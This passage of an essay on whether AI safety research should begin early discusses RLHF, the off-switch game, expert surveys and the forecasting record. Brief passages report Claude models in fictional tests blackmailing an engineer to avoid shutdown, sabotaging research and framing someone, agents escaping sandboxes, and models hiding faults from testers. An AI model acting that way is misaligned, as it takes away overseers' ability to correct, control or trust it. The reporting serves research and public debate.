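P(person prefers A to B) = exp(*R*_A) / (exp(*R*_A) + exp(*R*_B))

Clips with equal scores have a 50% chance of winning, and a clip one point ahead has a 73% chance. Meanwhile, the machine practised and learned to behave in ways that earned high scores. People had to judge less than 1% of its behaviour, and they taught it the backflip in about an hour of their time.

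AI companies later used the same method, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn language models into chatbots, with people comparing two answers instead of two clips. The researchers had tested it on Atari games and simulated robots and hadn't designed it for language models, but it worked on them because it requires only behaviour that people can compare. Early work doesn't have to predict the final design correctly if it depends on very little of that design.

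The case is weaker than it first looks. Christiano and colleagues wrote that others had already tried the basic approach, and they listed more than a dozen earlier studies of learning from human ratings or comparisons. Someone else might well have scaled it up for commercial reasons. They also had working deep-learning systems to experiment on, so LeCun could count this as safety work developed alongside the technology. The method also made chatbots much more useful, which helped start the commercial race that now worries Russell.

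More abstract work has been used much less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, spent years on the mathematics of idealised reasoners. In 2016 its researchers published a method for such a reasoner to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it had not yet proved. The mathematics was respectable, but it has had little effect on how companies train language models. In 2024 the institute shifted its priorities to policy and public communication.

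Russell's group at Berkeley described a game in which a person and a robot both try to get what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot treats instructions as evidence about the person's wishes. Reaching for the off switch is also evidence, so the robot has a reason to let the person switch it off. Slate Star Codex describes a difficulty with this approach. A robot might conclude that somebody values a paperclip at 80 cents, when they actually value it at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. The robot can't learn this if it never considered the possibility, but if it considers every possibility, it can't learn anything general. Russell admitted that there was "no working example" of a machine that could handle this.

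Christiano and colleagues described their method as an instance of the Berkeley game in which the person can only state preferences, but they took their algorithm mainly from earlier experimental work. Russell's diagnosis also fits today's machines less well than it fitted those of 2019. He had blamed fixed objectives that people specify badly. In his Senate statement, he said that language models learn to imitate people and that nobody knows what their objectives are, which he considered worse. So machines of a rather different kind arrived within a few years of his book, as Hanson had warned they might. On this record, *f* has been well above zero for experiments on existing systems and close to zero for theories of ideal systems.

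### How well today's methods carry over

Even experimental work may fail when the machines change. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines such a failure in Anthropic's Claude models. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the human feedback that taught the model to behave well came from ordinary chat. That had been enough for chatbots, but not for models that could use tools and act on their own. In fictional test scenarios, some of these models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

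The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
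| More examples of that kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice examples, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, so these examples looked least like the tests. Training on them still worked as well as 28 times as much training on near-copies of the tests, and it produced the best behaviour in a separate, broader assessment. Training on the near-copies improved the test scores but did little for behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples alone. They also wrote that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system, and that their methods may work less well as models become more capable.

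In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind report similar surprises. Removing bad examples from a model's training data often failed to remove the bad behaviour. In some cases, having a different model write the answers to a small set of prompts eliminated blackmail, but deleting those prompts made no difference. They still don't know which features of the data transmit the behaviour.

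Anthropic's most recent assessment is gloomier than the one in May. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, had mostly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks completely. Over the past year it moved towards work that should help within 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had described a similar change in their team at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

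Ng could fairly cite these changes, since two of the best-equipped teams in the field decided that their more ambitious long-term research was not the best use of their time. But when the need became urgent, both laboratories already had people who knew how to look inside a model, and Lindsey's team has been using those skills to investigate real incidents in which Claude attacked computer systems. Ord had predicted roughly this, that training people early would keep its value better than early research on specific problems.

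Later researchers may also have much better help from AI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to correct ten known faults in a model, including deception and flattery. They gave 28 experienced human researchers up to eight hours for the same task, and the best of the agents' methods beat theirs. If such agents keep improving, a year of safety work in 2030 could achieve far more than a year in 2019 did, which lowers *f* and strengthens the case for waiting. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had public tests, so that the agents could tell whether a correction had worked. If a machine could hide its faults from its testers, somebody would have to develop reliable tests before the agents could start.

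## What surveys and the forecasting record show

The case for waiting would be stronger if most people who build AI agreed with it. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to show that they did. He complained that Bostrom's evidence on when human-level AI might arrive came mainly from opinion surveys, and he responded with his own survey.

### Etzioni's single question

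Etzioni surveyed fellows of AAAI, an association of AI researchers that gives the title for long and significant contributions to the field. AAAI wrote to 193 fellows for him in March 2016, according to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked the fellows when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty (41%) replied.

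| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

That September Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He had added the last two rows to get 92.5%. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* repeats his conclusion that about 92% thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". To conclude from this that it was "not a threat", he had to assume that a machine more than 25 years away threatens nobody, and he never asked the fellows whether they believed that.

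The third answer also covers very different opinions. One fellow commented, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely", which is close to Ng's view. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 would have given the same answer. Etzioni told Inverse, an online magazine, that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years, so even he didn't dismiss a danger just because it was distant.

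### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine that November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked nothing about danger. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey and was surprised to be counted among those who saw no threat. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close, and he thought the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates.

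Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. "Inevitable" slightly overstates the result, since the fellows could expect superintelligence without thinking it certain, but three quarters of them did expect it. Dafoe and Russell also said that by Etzioni's reasoning people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The comparison is imperfect because scientists can already measure the warming and know what causes it, but it does show that distance in time alone is no reason to ignore a danger, especially one with a long lead time.

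Their description of Bostrom's evidence is less reliable. They wrote that he had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Müller and Bostrom (2016) did write to 100 such researchers for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, but only 29 replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people.

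Readers also can't check Dafoe and Russell's claim against the published tables, which give only averages. The 29 researchers gave bad outcomes an average chance of 13% and extremely bad ones 8%, or 21% together. If ten had said 60% and the other 19 had said zero, the average would still have been about 21%, but only about a third of the researchers would have given a chance above 15%. Dafoe and Russell may have worked from the raw data, which Müller and Bostrom put online.

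Etzioni also had some reason to distrust the wider survey. Müller and Bostrom contacted about 550 people in four groups and received 170 replies, 115 of them from people on the lists of conferences the two had organised or hosted. The conference groups put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about 35%, compared with 21% among the most cited researchers and 19% among members of the Greek AI association. Their answers therefore considerably raised the paper's headline figure of roughly one in three.

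The two surveys' results on timing hardly differ, though. The median answer among the most cited researchers was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, and then a 50% chance of superintelligence within another 30 years. A researcher who believed that would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey.

MIT Technology Review printed Etzioni's response below the article. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted an apology by email. He was glad that all three of them wanted to assess the risk using data, and said his article had "offered unique data on this topic". He didn't address the objection that his data were about dates. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

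### When, how dangerous, and whether to work on it now

Other researchers were already asking the questions Etzioni had left out. In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). In October 2023 the group asked nearly the same questions of authors from six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) contains the detailed answers.

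Both surveys summarised Russell's argument about badly specified objectives. Respondents then said whether this was an important problem and how valuable it was to work on it today.

| Question | Answer | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | Year with a 50% chance | 2061 | 2047 |
| How will such machines affect humanity? | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |
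| Does Russell's argument point at an important problem? | At least moderately important | 70% | 86% |
| How valuable is it to work on this today, compared with other problems in AI? | Less or much less valuable | 63% | 30% |
| | As valuable | 28% | 39% |
| | More or much more valuable | 8% | 31% |

The 63% is the best survey evidence that Ng's colleagues agreed with him. In 2016 most researchers accepted that Russell had found a real problem, but most also thought other problems were more valuable to work on. By 2023 fewer than a third thought so, about as many as thought Russell's problem was more valuable. The surveys don't show why opinions changed. Some researchers may have decided that the danger was closer, and others that the work had become easier because they could now experiment on language models. Even in 2023, 69% did not think the problem more valuable to work on than others,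 although 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field.

The answers about dates are much less reliable. In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), some respondents estimated when machines could do every task, and others when machines could do every occupation. The two dates should be about the same, but answers to the first question gave an even chance by 2047 and answers to the second gave an even chance by 2116. Wording also mattered within the first question. People who named a year for a 50% chance effectively predicted a wait of 17 years, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years predicted 34, which puts Etzioni's 25-year cutoff between the two.

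Between 41% and 51% of the 2023 sample, depending on the question's wording, considered at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe loss of control plausible. When the question covered only the next 100 years, the median estimate was 5%. Ng's illustrative figure for a takeover in the same period was one in ten million, 500,000 times smaller. The survey question covers more kinds of disaster than Ng's calculation, and few AI researchers have practice at estimating small probabilities. Superforecasters do have that practice, and in a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, which is 38,000 times Ng's figure.

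In the same survey, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks came to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, which gives Ng some support. A researcher can believe this and still worry about AI risk, for example if the public is afraid of conscious robots and the researcher is worried about AI systems with bad objectives.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that the survey's organisers had left out conferences on AI ethics. Only 15% of those invited responded, and Mitchell, who had ignored her own invitation, suspected that people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents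 who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This makes it unlikely that the result came from people already worried about AI, but it doesn't address Mitchell's objection about whose expertise counts.

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and the answers seem to contradict these results. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% named existential risk, against 11% for malicious use, 10% for other misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. Another 4% named alignment and control. This is good evidence that extinction does not dominate researchers' thinking, but much weaker evidence that they consider it negligible, because a person who sees a 5% chance of extinction may well worry more about fraud, which is already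 happening.

Experts' estimates range from effectively zero, from LeCun, to 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examines this disagreement through a survey of 111 experts. They fell roughly into two camps, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that people might be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Bostrom's point about resources and off switches. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the argument may make people worried, or people who are already worried may seek it out. LeCun has publicly debated the argument with Russell and remains unconvinced, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

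The newest large survey covers nearer dangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% if organisations carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, the number fell to five. "Catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and a bad enough cyberattack could cause the latter without any superintelligence. The study provides little evidence about Bostrom's scenario, but the experts clearly thought that work done in the next five years could reduce the risk of catastrophe.

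### How the forecasts turned out

Etzioni's ten-year window closed in March 2026 without a superintelligence, as the 80 fellows had predicted. That is the only part of their forecast that can be checked so far. Only six of them expected superintelligence in the next window, which runs until 2041.

In early 2020 Etzioni set a more useful test. Writing again in MIT Technology Review, he listed "canaries", achievements that would warn people that human-level AI was approaching. He quoted the Mars comparison and wrote that until the canaries started dying, Ng was "entirely correct". There were four:

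- **Conversation.** Etzioni had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit in his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa didn't know. He said a substantive dialogue on a rich topic would count as a warning. ChatGPT could manage one by the end of 2022.
- **Driving.** He wanted cars that drove as well as people. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and the company reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have there. But they drive only in areas that Waymo has prepared for them.
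- **Medicine.** He wanted an AI doctor that could interview patients and deal with complications. In a study published in Nature in 2025, Google's AMIE system questioned actors playing patients by text and diagnosed them more accurately than family doctors did. Actors on a chat screen are easier than a ward full of sick people.
- **Framing its own learning problems.** The AI agents that Chen and colleagues tested devised better corrections for faulty models than experienced researchers did, but people had chosen the faults.

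One of Etzioni's four warning signs, which he called "canaries", has appeared, and the other three have at least partly appeared. By Etzioni's own test, Ng's comparison stopped being "entirely correct" in about 2022. Etzioni expected "ample time" to design reliable off-switches after the first sign appeared, but four years after it did, OpenAI's agents were still getting out of their sandboxes.

Later progress also undercut Ng's 2015 argument from weak machine translation that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Translation did need new ideas, but an important one came quickly. In June 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and tested it first on translation. By 2024 human judges at WMT, an annual translation contest, ranked a general-purpose chatbot model among the best systems for most language pairs. These models are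 still trained on vastly more text than any person reads, so Ng was probably right that people learn differently, but he was wrong to treat that difference as a sign that good machine translation was far off.

The largest forecasting errors have been in mathematics. In 2016 the researchers in Grace's survey expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard undergraduate contest, and 43 years to routinely choose and prove theorems good enough for top journals. In November 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam, on which the best human scored 90.

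In November 2026 mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. This doesn't meet the conditions of the 2016 question, which required the machine to do such work routinely and alone. But hardly anyone in 2016 would have expected this theorem to come first. Even recent forecasters were cautious. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the seven problems by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

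AI agents have also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

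In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, checked 18 months of predictions about AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Ng argued at NIPS in 2015 that the limits of superforecasters were a reason not to look far ahead. Todd's results suggest that those limits can lead people to underestimate progress.

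Eighteen months is a short record, though, and it covers an unusually fast period. Over a longer period, forecasters also made the opposite error and expected some advances too early. The 2016 researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in under six years, and in 2023 researchers were still waiting for it. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks between 2016 and the later surveys, and forecasts for 15 of them had moved later. AI has advanced fastest at working with text and code, and more slowly at physical tasks such as folding laundry.

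The forecasting record weakens the timing claim, which requires being fairly sure that superintelligence won't arrive within the lead time. People in the field were off by about 25 years in predicting AI's progress on the Putnam math competition, and with errors that large, no one can safely rule out superintelligence in the 2040s. Errors in both directions widen the range of plausible dates, including early ones.

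None of this amounts to superintelligence. Bostrom's definition covers social skills and general wisdom as well as science, and the best public result on the Remote Labor Index still falls short of a professional's standard in more than half of the projects. Mathematics may also be a poor guide to other work, because a computer can check a proof line by line and give the AI exact feedback on whether it has succeeded, while no such check exists for a business strategy or a peace treaty.

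A capable machine is also not necessarily dangerous. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not show whether the system that helped find it would resist being switched off. Researchers seem to judge capability and danger separately. Between 2016 and 2023, they moved their forecast of when machines would outperform people at every task 14 years earlier, while their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.
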